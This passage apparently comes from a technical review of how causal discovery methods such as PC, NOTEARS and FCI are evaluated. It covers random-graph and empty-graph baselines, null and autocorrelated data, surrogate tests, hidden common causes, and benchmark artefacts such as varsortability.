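Petersen demonstrated the procedure on the PC algorithm, using random true graphs with 10 variables and 400 observations from each graph. The true graphs had 30 of the 45 possible links in the dense setting and 15 in the sparse setting, with 1,000 graphs per setting. PC tends to place too few links when data are limited, so Petersen expected it to beat random graphs only in the sparse setting. PC placed an average of 13.3 links in the dense setting and 11.5 in the sparse one.

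The procedure used several scores besides the SHD. Orientation precision and recall measure how well the algorithm placed arrowheads on links that are in both graphs. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables with no link between them. The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph would lead a researcher to adjust for the wrong variables when estimating the effect of the first on the second. PC leaves some links undirected, so its SID has a lower and an upper bound.

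| Score | Dense: PC | Dense: random | Dense: share | Sparse: PC | Sparse: random | Sparse: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHD (lower is better) | 27.3 | 31.2 | 0.202 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 0.002 |
| Link precision | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.122 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Link recall | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Orientation precision | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.360 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.273 |
| Orientation recall | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.464 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.316 |
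| V-structures recovered | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.563 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.106 |
| SID, lower bound | 67.7 | 74.2 | 0.317 | 29.3 | 51.0 | 0.072 |
| SID, upper bound | 79.5 | 79.1 | 0.557 | 51.5 | 58.4 | 0.350 |

The "share" columns give the proportion of pairs in which the random graph did at least as well as PC. The random graphs' link precision matches the formula's values of 30/45 = 0.67 and 15/45 = 0.33. PC's precision was nearly the same in the two settings, at 0.85 and 0.9, but only the second value is far above guessing.

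The orientation scores hardly distinguish PC from random graphs, even in the sparse setting, where PC's average orientation precision was 0.9. A random graph in that setting shares only about four links with the true graph, so its orientation precision can easily be 0 or 1 by chance. Petersen concludes that such variable scores are of little use in this setting, and that studies should report each score's spread as well as its mean.

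### What the share measures

Petersen treats the share as a p-value and concludes that in the dense setting, PC does not differ significantly from random graphs on any score. The preprint gives two formulas for the share. The main-text formula counts the pairs in which PC's SHD is less than or equal to the random graph's, and the appendix formula counts those in which it is greater than or equal. Only the appendix formula fits the results. In the sparse setting, PC's SHD was lower by 11 on average, so PC did at least as well as the random graph in nearly all pairs, and the main-text formula would give a share close to 1 instead of 0.002.

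Even with the right formula, the share only estimates the probability that a random graph does at least as well as PC in a single run, which depends on how much the two score distributions overlap. More runs make this estimate more precise but do not move it towards zero. The share is therefore different from a p-value for a difference in means, which shrinks as runs are added if the means really differ.

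In the dense setting, for example, the middle 95% of SHDs ran from 21 to 33 for PC and from 26 to 36 for the random graphs, which implies standard deviations of about 3. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference between the means is about 0.13. The difference is 3.9, or 2.9 if the random graphs' mean is 30.2, as reported in the appendix. Either way, it is more than 20 standard errors from zero, so PC was clearly better than random guessing on average.

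An algorithm that guessed at random would have a share of about 0.5, or slightly more because ties count in favour of the random graph, so the natural benchmark is 0.5, not 0.05. PC's share of 0.202 is far below that, with a standard error of 0.013. Another version of the paper reports that the difference in SHD averaged 2.8, with a 95% interval from −5 to 11. The interval includes zero, but it also describes how single runs vary, so this does not mean that the average difference could be zero.

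The share is still worth reporting, because users of an algorithm usually have only one dataset. In the dense setting, a random graph would match or beat PC's SHD about one time in five, which is a poor result for an algorithm given 400 observations. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, report the same quantity under a better name, "empirical comparison frequency". They tested GLM-DAGMA, a method that can learn causal graphs from binary data and counts as well as continuous measurements. Their comparison is stricter than Petersen's because each random graph has exactly as many links as the estimate it is compared with, whereas Petersen draws the number of links from all the runs together.

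GLM-DAGMA did much better than its random graphs. On binary data from sparse 10-variable graphs in which a few variables had most of the links, its mean SHD was 1.7, against 15.2 for the random graphs, and none of the 1,000 random graphs did as well. On count data from denser graphs of the same type, the means were 4.1 and 30.0, and the fraction of random graphs that did as well was 0.001.

### The Sachs data and the empty graph

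The share does become a p-value when there is only one dataset and one true graph. The comparison is then the Monte Carlo test described earlier, with the random graphs providing the null scores. Petersen ran this test on the Sachs data, a common benchmark of measurements of 11 proteins in single cells. Petersen used a version of the accepted causal graph that has 20 of the 55 possible links.

The test covered PC and four other algorithms. NOTEARS turns the search for a DAG into a continuous optimisation problem, LiNGAM relies on non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of the arrows, GES adds and removes links to improve a score, and BOSS searches over orderings of the variables. For each algorithm, Petersen drew 1,000 random graphs with the same number of links.

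| Algorithm | Links placed | SHD | Mean SHD of random graphs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.54 | 0.001 |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.10 | 0.050 |
| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.43 | 0.083 |
| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.24 | 0.114 |
| BOSS | 32 | 35 | 35.24 | 0.510 |

NOTEARS has the lowest SHD, but PC is further from random guessing. BOSS did no better than a typical random graph. These p-values leave out the 1 that the Monte Carlo formula adds. Including it changes PC's p-value to 0.002 and NOTEARS's to 0.051. After a Bonferroni correction for five tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.01, only PC is significantly better than random guessing.

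A graph with no links has a lower SHD than the graphs from all five algorithms. It needs 20 additions to become the accepted graph, so its SHD is 20. Each link that an algorithm adds to the empty graph lowers the SHD by one if both the link and its direction are correct, and raises it by one if the two variables are not linked. A correct link with the wrong direction leaves the SHD unchanged, because reversing a link and adding a missing one each count as one change. An algorithm therefore beats the empty graph only if it places more correctly directed links than false ones. If undirected links count as wrongly directed, NOTEARS placed two more false links than correctly directed ones, PC three more and BOSS fifteen more.

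The same reasoning gives the expected SHD of a random guess. A random link is false with probability 1 − T/M, and it is correct and correctly directed with probability T/(2M). Each added link therefore changes the SHD by

(1 − T/M) − T/(2M) = 1 − 1.5 × T/M

on average. For the Sachs graph, this is 1 − 1.5 × 20/55 = 0.45, so a random graph with 16 links should have an SHD of about 20 + 16 × 0.45 = 27.3. The simulated mean was 27.1. Adding random links lowers the expected SHD only if the true graph contains more than two thirds of all possible links. In sparser graphs, someone guessing at random would do best to place no links, whereas the same person would maximise F1 by placing all of them.

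Matching the number of links removes this advantage. Every random graph matched to the empty graph is empty too, so the empty graph's p-value is 1. The empty graph can also serve as a second baseline. Deng and colleagues compared GLM-DAGMA with the empty graph on count data, where they found no other usable software, and report that GLM-DAGMA's SHD was substantially lower in all settings.

Petersen suggests ranking algorithms by their p-values instead of their SHDs. The p-value better indicates whether an algorithm used the data, but it doesn't measure accuracy. On the Sachs graph, an algorithm that placed only three links, all of them correct, would have a p-value of 0.043 on the exact skeleton test. One that placed 30 links and got 17 right would have a p-value of 0.0006, even though nearly half of its links were false. Petersen also suggests tuning the algorithms to place the same number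 of links before comparing them, which avoids this problem.

### What counts as a random guess

All of these baselines depend on how many links the random graph has and where those links can go. Petersen gives the random graph the same number of links as the algorithm produced, reasoning that users normally choose a setting in advance, such as PC's significance level, and that this setting determines the number of links in a given dataset. If users tune the setting to the data, Petersen recommends simulation instead of the exact test.

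The number of links an algorithm places always depends partly on the data. In the dense simulations, PC placed 7 to 19 links at the same significance level. But the exact test does not require the number to be chosen in advance. If the links are placed at random given their number, the count of correct links follows a hypergeometric distribution, however that number was determined. Because the test treats the number as fixed, it doesn't measure how well an algorithm estimates it.

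An algorithm that learns from example graphs would not deserve that credit if it had only learned the density shared by all the training and test graphs. Petersen therefore recommends testing such algorithms on graphs of several densities and reporting the results separately for each density.

The second choice is to make every possible link equally likely, which produces an Erdős–Rényi graph. Petersen assumes this for both the true graph and the guess, but the urn argument requires it only for the guess, since the white balls can be any fixed set of links. The assumption makes the baseline weak. If one variable in the true graph is a hub with links to most of the others, an algorithm that identified only the hub would easily beat a uniform guess. For graphs with hubs or clusters, Petersen suggests simulating random graphs of the same type.

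In slides responding to a talk by Petersen, *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk* (2025), the statistician Vanessa Didelez recommends including random guesses in every simulation but objects to calling them negative controls. Negative controls detect or measure bias, whereas a random guess represents the null hypothesis that a graph uses no information from the data. Didelez also asked about other kinds of random guess and points out that Petersen's test requires the true graph, which is rarely available outside simulations.

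### Comparing a graph with relabelled copies

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri et al., 2025) presents a way to test a graph proposed by an expert or an algorithm without knowing the true graph. The proposed graph implies that certain variables are independent, sometimes only when other variables are held fixed, and the researcher counts how many of these independencies the data violate. This count is hard to interpret alone because some violations will occur by chance and others are likely in any imperfect graph.

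The researcher therefore shuffles the names of the variables while leaving the arrows in place, and counts the violations again. Repeating this many times produces a null distribution, and the p-value is the share of relabelled copies that have no more violations than the proposed graph. The test falsifies the graph unless it has significantly fewer violations than its copies, so the burden of proof is on the graph, as it is on the algorithm in Coston's test of predictive algorithms.

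A relabelled copy has the same number of links as the original and the same hubs, chains and clusters. It is a more demanding comparison than a uniform random graph because the proposed graph can't outperform it just by having a realistic shape. Eulig and colleagues applied the test to simulated data and to real data from fields such as biology and cloud monitoring. The test did not falsify the true graphs and was likely to falsify the wrong graphs of a hypothetical user.

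Small or symmetrical graphs are harder to test. The graph A → B → C implies only that A and C are independent given B. There are six ways to assign the three names, and two of them, the original and its reverse, imply this same independence. Even if the data fit the graph perfectly, its p-value cannot fall below 2/6 = 0.33, so failing the test is not evidence against the graph. The test also cannot distinguish a causal chain from its reverse. Didelez argues that a comparison with random graphs concerns statistical fit, and that causal claims need evidence from interventions or something similar. This applies fully to the relabelling test, but less to Petersen's procedure when the true graph is known to be causal, because scores such as the SHD then count wrong directions as errors.

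A more serious problem arises if an algorithm built the graph from the same data. Most algorithms choose links based on which variables are independent in the sample, so the graph will fit those independencies whether or not they reflect the real causal structure. The relabelled copies were not fitted to the sample this way. Petersen describes this as overfitting and notes that Eulig and colleagues acknowledge it.

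Suppose that PC analyses 10 unrelated variables at the 0.05 level and returns a graph with two false links that share no variable. The other 43 pairs all tested as independent, so the graph has no violations if the test checks only pairs. A relabelled copy will have at least one violation unless its two links fall on the same two pairs. Two such links can be placed in 630 ways, so the p-value is 1/630, or about 0.002, and the test would strongly favour the graph even though both links are false.

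Petersen proposes splitting the data, building the graph on one part and testing it on the other. In the example, the two pairs would probably look independent in the second part, and the graph would lose its advantage over the copies. Splitting requires a large enough sample, because it leaves less data for each step. Without a split, a failure is more informative than a pass, because overfitting favours the algorithm. Didelez reports one such failure, in which the graphs that NOTEARS and another algorithm, CAM, produced from the Sachs data were no better than relabelled copies.

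## Causal discovery on data with no causal links

Random graphs are a useful baseline only if the true graph contains links that they can match by chance. If the true graph is empty, every link in the algorithm's graph or a random graph is false. A random graph with as many links as the algorithm reported then has the same SHD, so the comparison is uninformative. The relevant measure is the number of links the algorithm reports.

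### Scoring against an empty graph

Most of the usual scores fail on data with no causal links. Recall is undefined because there are no true links to find. Precision is zero whether the algorithm reports one false link or a hundred. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) still works, and equals the number of reported links because each must be removed to match the true graph.

When the data have no causal links, the useful measures are the number of false links and the probability of reporting any. For example, 20 independent variables form 190 pairs. At the 0.05 level, the first round of the PC algorithm leaves 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false links on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false links is 0.95^190, or about 1 in 17,000.

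PC never restores a deleted link in later rounds, so the expected number in the final graph is at most 9.5, but it may not be much lower. PC retests a link while holding fixed other variables linked to either end. About one false link in six has no such neighbours, so PC doesn't retest it. For the others, holding an unrelated variable fixed barely changes the correlation in a large sample, so the links that disappear are mostly those that only just passed the first test.

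PC also assigns directions to some false links. When two of them meet at the same variable, PC usually points both toward it, forming a v-structure. After the first round, the 20 variables contain about eight such pairs on average, so PC can report definite causal directions in pure noise.

For this dataset, a Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/190 = 0.00026, which gives the first round at most a 5% chance of leaving any false link. Later rounds only delete links, so the same limit holds for the final graph.

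However, PC deletes a link as soon as one test finds no dependence, which keeps the false-link count down but also removes true links. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that tests become less sensitive as PC holds more variables fixed, and that wrongly deleting links can also make the remaining arrows point the wrong way. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z with weak effects. If PC misses the dependence between X and Z in the first round, it deletes that link and never tests the pair with Y held fixed. It then outputs a graph in which X and Z both cause Y, and none of its test results contradict this. A low false-link count on null data therefore needs a positive control alongside it.

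### Why no conditional test is safe for every null

The Bonferroni guarantee requires valid first-round tests. When cases are independent, these are easy to obtain because shuffling one variable gives an exact test of whether two variables are related. Later rounds test whether X and Y are independent given a third variable Z, but shuffling X would also destroy its relation to Z.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no general substitute exists. Their theorem covers all distributions of X, Y and Z that have a density, and it holds at any sample size:

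If a test rejects with probability at most α whenever X and Y are independent given Z, then it also rejects with probability at most α whenever they are dependent given Z.

A conditional independence test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every null distribution detects any real conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random.

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with two variables, A and B, that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable, C, plus their own normal noise. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89 but are independent given C, because C contains the digit. No realistic analysis would examine the thirtieth decimal place, so A and B appear strongly dependent and C appears irrelevant. A test can avoid this false positive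 only by also missing real dependence given C when the data look the same. Shah and Peters showed that for every conditional dependence, there is a case of conditional independence that the test cannot distinguish from it at the given sample size.

The theorem has exceptions. If Z takes only a few values, a researcher can test whether X and Y are independent within each value. Conditional independence is also testable if the distribution of X given Z is known, or if the relations between the variables change smoothly enough with Z. Shah and Peters propose predicting X and Y from Z with two regressions and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test mainly requires the product of the regressions' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

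Most practical tests promise less than the theorem demands. They claim only that for each null distribution, the error rate eventually falls to the nominal level as the sample grows, without naming a sample size that suffices for all of them. Earlier papers claimed tests that keep this weaker promise and eventually detect every dependence, but their proofs were wrong. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that no such test exists. Useful tests remain possible, however. Sutherland constructs one whose power in large samples approaches

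α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

where Δ measures the strength of the conditional dependence and δ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The power is above α for every real dependence and reaches 1 when Δ is at least δ. With α = 0.05, a dependence a tenth as strong as the threshold would have a power of 0.145.

The guarantee for 20 unrelated variables still holds despite these results, because PC keeps a link only if an unconditional test first finds dependence. The results matter once some links are real. If Z is a measured cause of both X and Y, PC can delete the false link between X and Y only with a conditional test, and good performance on unrelated variables does not show that this test works. Null datasets should therefore include pairs that are independent only given a third variable. The error rates measured on them apply only to distributions like those in the simulation.

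Hidden decimal places are unlikely to explain most false positives in practice. He and colleagues studied a popular family of conditional tests and traced the problem to errors in estimating how A and B vary with C. If the regressions miss part of C's effect on both A and B, the prediction errors for A and B share that part and look dependent. Simulations with only linear relations would not reveal this fault in a test that uses linear regression.

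### Why unrelated time series look related

So far, the rows of the dataset have been independent. In a time series, each value usually depends on earlier ones (autocorrelation), which makes standard tests produce far more false positives.

The size of the problem follows from a formula that Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use for the correlation r between two independent series of length T:

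variance of r ≈ (1/T) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − u/T) × a(u) × b(u)]

The sum runs over all lags u from 1 to T − 1, and a(u) and b(u) are the correlations of each series with itself u steps earlier. If either series has no autocorrelation, the sum is zero and the variance is the usual 1/T.

If each value in both series is 0.9 times the previous value plus fresh noise, then a(u) and b(u) both equal 0.9^u, and their product is 0.81^u. For T = 200, the bracket comes to 9.3, so the variance is 9.3/200 = 0.0465. The standard deviation is therefore 0.22, compared with 0.07 from the usual formula.

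An ordinary 5% test reports a correlation if |r| exceeds 0.139. This limit is only 0.64 true standard deviations from zero, so the test reports a correlation between the independent series about 52% of the time. On 20 such series, the first round of PC would leave about 99 false links instead of 9.5. Longer series would not help, because the true and assumed standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

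Cliff and colleagues correct the test by replacing the number of points with an effective sample size of 1 + 1/variance. In the example, the 200 points count as only about 22 independent ones.

### Surrogate data

Another remedy is to build the null distribution from surrogate series, which are artificial versions of one series that behave like it but have no relation to the other. The researcher correlates each surrogate with the other series and ranks the real correlation among the surrogate correlations, as in any Monte Carlo test. The outcome depends on which features of the original series the surrogates preserve.

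| Surrogate | How it works | What it preserves | What it loses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Puts the values in random order | The set of values | All dependence on the past |
| Phase randomisation | Splits the series into sine waves, shifts each at random and adds them up | The strength of each wave, and so the autocorrelation | The set of values and any nonlinear structure |
| Amplitude-adjusted phase randomisation | Also restores the original values | The set of values and, approximately, the autocorrelation | Other nonlinear structure |
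| Circular shift | Moves the series in time and wraps the end round to the start | The values and their order, except at the join | Continuity at the join |

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) tested shuffling and phase randomisation on simulated pairs of independent island populations. The populations drifted as random walks in one simulation, and deaths kept them near an equilibrium in the other. Shuffling produced false positives in 30% to 92% of cases. It removes autocorrelation, so the shuffled series correlate too weakly with the other series, and the real correlation looks exceptional by comparison. Phase randomisation assumes a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Its false positive rate was 4% when its assumptions held, but 21% for the random walks.

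The same researchers, Yuan and Shou, ran a larger comparison in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (2024), using ten simulated systems, eight of them stationary or apparently so. They report that every established test they tried, including amplitude-adjusted surrogates and circular shifts, exceeded the 5% false positive rate on at least one stationary system. Their own truncated time-shift test was the only one that did not exceed it on any stationary system.

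That test cuts r points from each end of series x and compares what remains with every stretch of series y of the same length, shifted by up to r steps in either direction. It then counts B, the number of alignments, including the true (unshifted) one, whose correlation is at least as high as that of the true alignment. Yuan and Shou prove that B/(r + 1) is a valid p-value if y is stationary. The usual ranking argument, which would give B/(2r + 1), does not apply because neighbouring shifts are almost identical, so the alignments are not independent draws. With r = 19, for example, the true alignment must have a higher correlation than all 38 others to reach a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05.

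In exchange for this protection, the new test generally detected real relations less often than the others on linear autoregressive series. It can also miss a relation that acts after a delay, unless the researcher shifts one series by the right amount beforehand. Choosing that shift by looking at the data would invalidate the test.

### Granger causality and cross mapping

Correlation has no direction, so researchers who want to infer the direction of causation often use Granger causality. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves predictions of Y made from Y's own past. The method takes each series' history into account, but that may not make it immune to autocorrelation.

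Cliff and colleagues checked this on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. They paired recordings from different people and different brain regions, which should be unrelated, and filtered them as researchers commonly do. They tested 1,000 pairs at the 5% significance level, with 800 time points in each recording.

| Test | Standard test | After prewhitening | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
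| Mutual information | 41.8% | over 88% | 4.7% |
| Granger causality, history length fitted to the data | 16.9% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| Granger causality, history length of 100 | 66% | 83.3% | 6.5% |

Prewhitening, which filters the series to remove their autocorrelation before testing, raised the error rate. The filter comes from a model fitted to limited data, and any autocorrelation the model misses still distorts the test. Including more history also raised the error rate, because the standard test relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate with every added term. In simulations, the standard Granger tests needed around 100,000 time points to reach the correct error rate.

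*Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) introduces PCMCI, a remedy for this problem within the PC family. PCMCI tests a link from X to Y while holding fixed the estimated direct causes of both, including their own past values. In the example of the two autoregressive series, holding each series' previous value fixed leaves only fresh noise, for which the ordinary test is correct. The method works only as well as its estimate of those direct causes.

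Surrogates are poorly suited to testing Granger causality. The null hypothesis is that X's past does not help predict Y, which can be true even if the two series are strongly related, for example because Y drives X. Most surrogates remove every relation between the series, so a significant result may reflect the influence of Y on X. Yuan and Shou therefore left Granger statistics out of their comparison.

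Convergent cross mapping is a method for nonlinear systems such as interacting species. If Y influences X, the history of X should contain traces of Y, so the method estimates Y from that history. The accuracy of the estimate is called cross-map skill. It has no known null distribution, so its false positive rate depends on the choice of surrogates. Yuan and Shou measured false positive rates only for ordinary correlation and mutual information, but their proof covers any statistic, so their test would also keep the rate for cross-map skill at 5% or less on stationary series. Because the null hypothesis is still independence, a significant result shows only that X and Y are related, not that Y causes X.

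They applied the test to the ends of ice ages, using a statistic similar to cross-map skill. Until about a million years ago, ice ages ended roughly every 41,000 years, the same period as changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis. This match is weak evidence of a causal link, because two independent cycles of the same length can correlate strongly. The researchers compared 36 ice age endings from the past two million years with 20,000 time-shifted copies of each of three orbital cycles, and found a significant relation only for axial tilt.

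### Links through a hidden cause

A dataset can also have no causal links among its variables even though they are statistically dependent. Suppose an unmeasured variable causes both X and Y, and neither affects the other. Faltenbacher and colleagues point out that PC returns an undirected link between X and Y in this case. Because PC assumes no hidden common causes, the link means that either X causes Y or Y causes X, and both are false.

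The error rate of the independence test is irrelevant here, because X and Y really are dependent. More data makes PC more likely to report the false link, and a stricter threshold only increases the amount of data needed. If a single hidden variable affected all 20 variables in the earlier example, PC would link all 190 pairs given enough data.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an extension of PC, allows for hidden common causes. For the two variables, it returns a link with a circle at each end, written X o–o Y. A circle means the data do not determine whether that end has an arrowhead. The result is compatible with X causing Y, Y causing X or a hidden cause of both. FCI avoids the false claim but cannot rule out a direct effect.

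More variables can settle the question. Suppose that A, B, C and D have no effects on each other, but one hidden variable affects A and B, another affects B and C, and a third affects C and D. With accurate tests, both algorithms keep the links A–B, B–C and C–D and delete the rest:

1. A and C are independent without holding B fixed, so the links A–B and B–C must both have arrowheads at B.
2. B and D are independent without holding C fixed, so the links B–C and C–D must both have arrowheads at C.
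3. The link between B and C now has an arrowhead at each end.

In PC, the third result is a contradiction, because B cannot cause C while C causes B. Faltenbacher and colleagues call this an orientation conflict and treat it as a warning that an assumption has failed or a test result is wrong. Some versions of PC resolve the conflict automatically, for example by letting the later arrow overwrite the earlier one, so users don't see the warning. PC also wrongly reports that A causes B and that D causes C.

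In FCI, the double-headed link B ↔ C means that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden cause, which is correct. The other two links become A o→ B and D o→ C, which rule out an effect of B on A or of C on D but allow effects in the opposite direction.

Counting links would give FCI and PC the same score on this dataset, although only PC makes false causal claims. Evaluations on data with hidden causes should therefore count false arrows and other false causal claims instead of links.

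Granger causality is vulnerable to the same problem. In an example from Yuan and Shou's 2022 review, an unobserved X affects Y after one time step and Z after two. Because Y responds to X before Z does, Y helps predict Z, and the method wrongly identifies Y as a cause of Z.

### Combining eleven methods on all-null data

Different methods make different mistakes, so requiring several to agree might reduce false findings. Gupta and De (2026) tested this idea in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* by combining eleven methods, including Granger causality, Bayesian networks and ordinary regression techniques. Their system scores each pair of a possible cause and an outcome from 0 to 1. A score of 0.4 counts as "Moderate" agreement and one above 0.7 as "Strong".

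In Gupta and De's main simulation, which had 18 true links, the individual methods reported some evidence for 27.7% of the unrelated pairs on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reduced this only to 23.9%. It cannot correct p-values that are wrong, and they acknowledge that several of their methods treat repeated measurements of the same unit as independent. The combined score reached 0.4 for only 0.03% of the unrelated pairs.

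Gupta and De then built an all-null control of three datasets in which all six outcomes were autocorrelated noise. Each dataset had 95 possible causes, giving 570 null pairs. Of the null pairs, 0.47% reached 0.4, about sixteen times the rate in the main simulation. The system scales evidence relative to the strongest candidate for each outcome, so some candidate always ranks first, even if none has any effect.

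A rate of 0.47% amounts to about 2.7 false findings per dataset. The top candidate for a null outcome scored 0.40 on average, exactly at the threshold, so an analyst with six null outcomes should expect at least one "Moderate" finding. Gupta and De therefore advise against trusting such a finding when it is the only one that stands out for its outcome, and suggest checking whether the supposed cause improves predictions on later data.

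No null pair reached the "Strong" level, but this is weak evidence of reliability because only about 1% of the true pairs in the main simulation did. Half of the true pairs did not reach even the "Moderate" threshold.

Agreement also offers little protection against a hidden common cause, because one can mislead all eleven methods at once, as Gupta and De note. In their simulation with hidden causes, no unrelated pair reached 0.4, but this result depends on how strong those causes were. The all-null control cannot test for hidden common causes because its outcomes share no causes with the candidates.

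## Benchmark datasets that give the answer away

Testing a method on data without causal links can show whether it invents relations, but not how it finds real ones. If a benchmark's simulated data contain a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer, a method can score well by using the cue instead of discovering causes, and it will do worse on data without the cue.

### Variance that grows along the causal order

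Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found such a cue in the most common kind of simulated data, the linear additive noise model. Each variable in it is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Take the chain X → Y → Z, with all weights and noise variances equal to 1:

- X = N₁, with variance 1
- Y = X + N₂, with variance 1 + 1 = 2
- Z = Y + N₃, with variance 2 + 1 = 3

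Each variable inherits the variance of its cause and adds noise of its own, so sorting the three by variance recovers their causal order.

Benchmarks usually draw the weights at random, often with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. If A causes B with weight w and nothing else connects them, the variance of B is at least w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of B's own noise. So B varies more than A whenever the absolute weight exceeds 1, which happens in two thirds of draws. B also varies more than A at smaller weights if its noise is large enough.

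Varsortability measures how well the order of variables by increasing variance agrees with their causal order. It is the share of directed paths that end in a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from, with ties counting as half. Variance rises along all three paths in the chain (X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z), so its varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means variance gives no information about causal order, and 0 means variance always falls from the start of a path to its end. In the simulations of Reisach and colleagues, which followed common practice, average varsortability was above 0.94.

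To test how well the cue works alone, they wrote a baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it using the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients become arrows. On 50-variable graphs, this baseline matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. When they standardised the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances also did much worse, while the version that allows unequal noise variances improved.

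Nonlinear simulations can contain the same cue. On one set of sparse nonlinear graphs, sorting the variables by variance and drawing an arrow from each variable to all later ones gave a mean structural intervention distance of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

NOTEARS is sensitive to scale because it looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction error. For X and Y alone, the error of the graph X → Y is the variance of X, which is 1, plus the variance in Y that X cannot predict, also 1, for a total of 2. The error of the reverse graph is 2 for Y plus 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so NOTEARS favours the true direction. When both variables are standardised, each graph has a total error of 1.5. If the researcher recorded X in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 100, and the wrong direction would have the smaller error, 52 compared with 101.

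Lohse and Wahl (2024) report in *Sortability of Time Series Data* that Ng and colleagues explained the drop differently. NOTEARS assumes equal noise variances, and standardising breaks this assumption. In the chain, standardising changes the noise variances from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Ng and colleagues also gave examples in which such methods do badly despite high varsortability. The drop therefore does not prove that NOTEARS sorts by variance. But on either explanation, its good results depended on the scale of the data, which in practice often reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

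### A cue that survives standardising

Standardising does not change the share of a variable's variance that comes from its own noise. In the chain, noise accounts for all of X's variance, half of Y's and a third of Z's, so the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 for X and Y to 0.82 for Y and Z.

Computing the share of a variable's variance that comes from its causes requires the true graph. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, instead used R², the share explained by a regression on all the other variables. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance. The substitute is imperfect because R² does not always rise along the causal order. In the chain, R² is 0.50 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.67 for Z, because Y has neighbours on both sides, so R²-sortability is only 2/3. The tendency for R² to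 rise along the causal order is stronger in long chains. If the logarithm of the absolute weight is positive on average, the R² of the last variable approaches 1 as the chain grows.

Their second baseline, R²-SortnRegress, sorts by R² instead of variance. They tested it on standardised data from graphs with 20 variables and 40 links. On uniformly random graphs, it beat PC and matched or beat FGES, a fast version of GES, when R²-sortability was close to 1. On graphs where a few variables have most of the links, it beat both methods except at the lowest values of R²-sortability.

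Correlations alone can even reveal directions that PC cannot identify, such as the direction of a chain. In the 2021 study, a rule that chose the direction in which the correlations tend to increase was right 97% of the time on standardised data from ten-variable chains.

### Simulations without the cues

Standardising the data after they are generated doesn't solve the problem, so several researchers have changed how the data are generated. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, standardise each variable before using it to generate the next. In the chain, Z then gets half its variance from Y instead of two thirds. The correlation between each pair of neighbouring variables is 0.71, so the chain looks the same from either end.

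*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with its own, UUMC, and with three earlier or contemporary ones, including the DAG onion from *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024).

| Design | How it generates data | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parents | Rescales weights and noise as if a variable's causes were independent | Reversed on average | Reversed on average |
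| 50–50 | Gives causes and noise half the variance each | Neutral | Strongly reversed |
| Internal standardising | Standardises each variable before generating the next | Neutral | Near neutral in sparse graphs, reversed in dense ones |
| DAG onion | Samples uniformly from the joint distributions that fit the graph | Strongly reversed | Mild in sparse graphs, reversed in dense ones |
| UUMC | Draws weights and noise from a distribution that depends only on the number of direct causes, then rescales | Neutral | Mildly reversed |

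Herman and colleagues think a mild reversal of R²-sortability is realistic. Several effects of one cause can together predict it accurately because their noise partly cancels out, but the causes of a shared effect contain no information about that effect's noise.

On standard data, NOTEARS far outperformed every other algorithm except BOSS, which was close behind. On every alternative design, NOTEARS's performance dropped the most. BOSS also did much worse on these designs, though it performed best on data without varsortability. PC did noticeably better on 50–50 data than on the other alternatives, so the choice of design still affects the comparison.

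Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, conjecture that benchmark designers can move such artefacts but not eliminate them. Internal standardising, for example, restricts the weights to a region where more of the real dependences are too weak to detect reliably.

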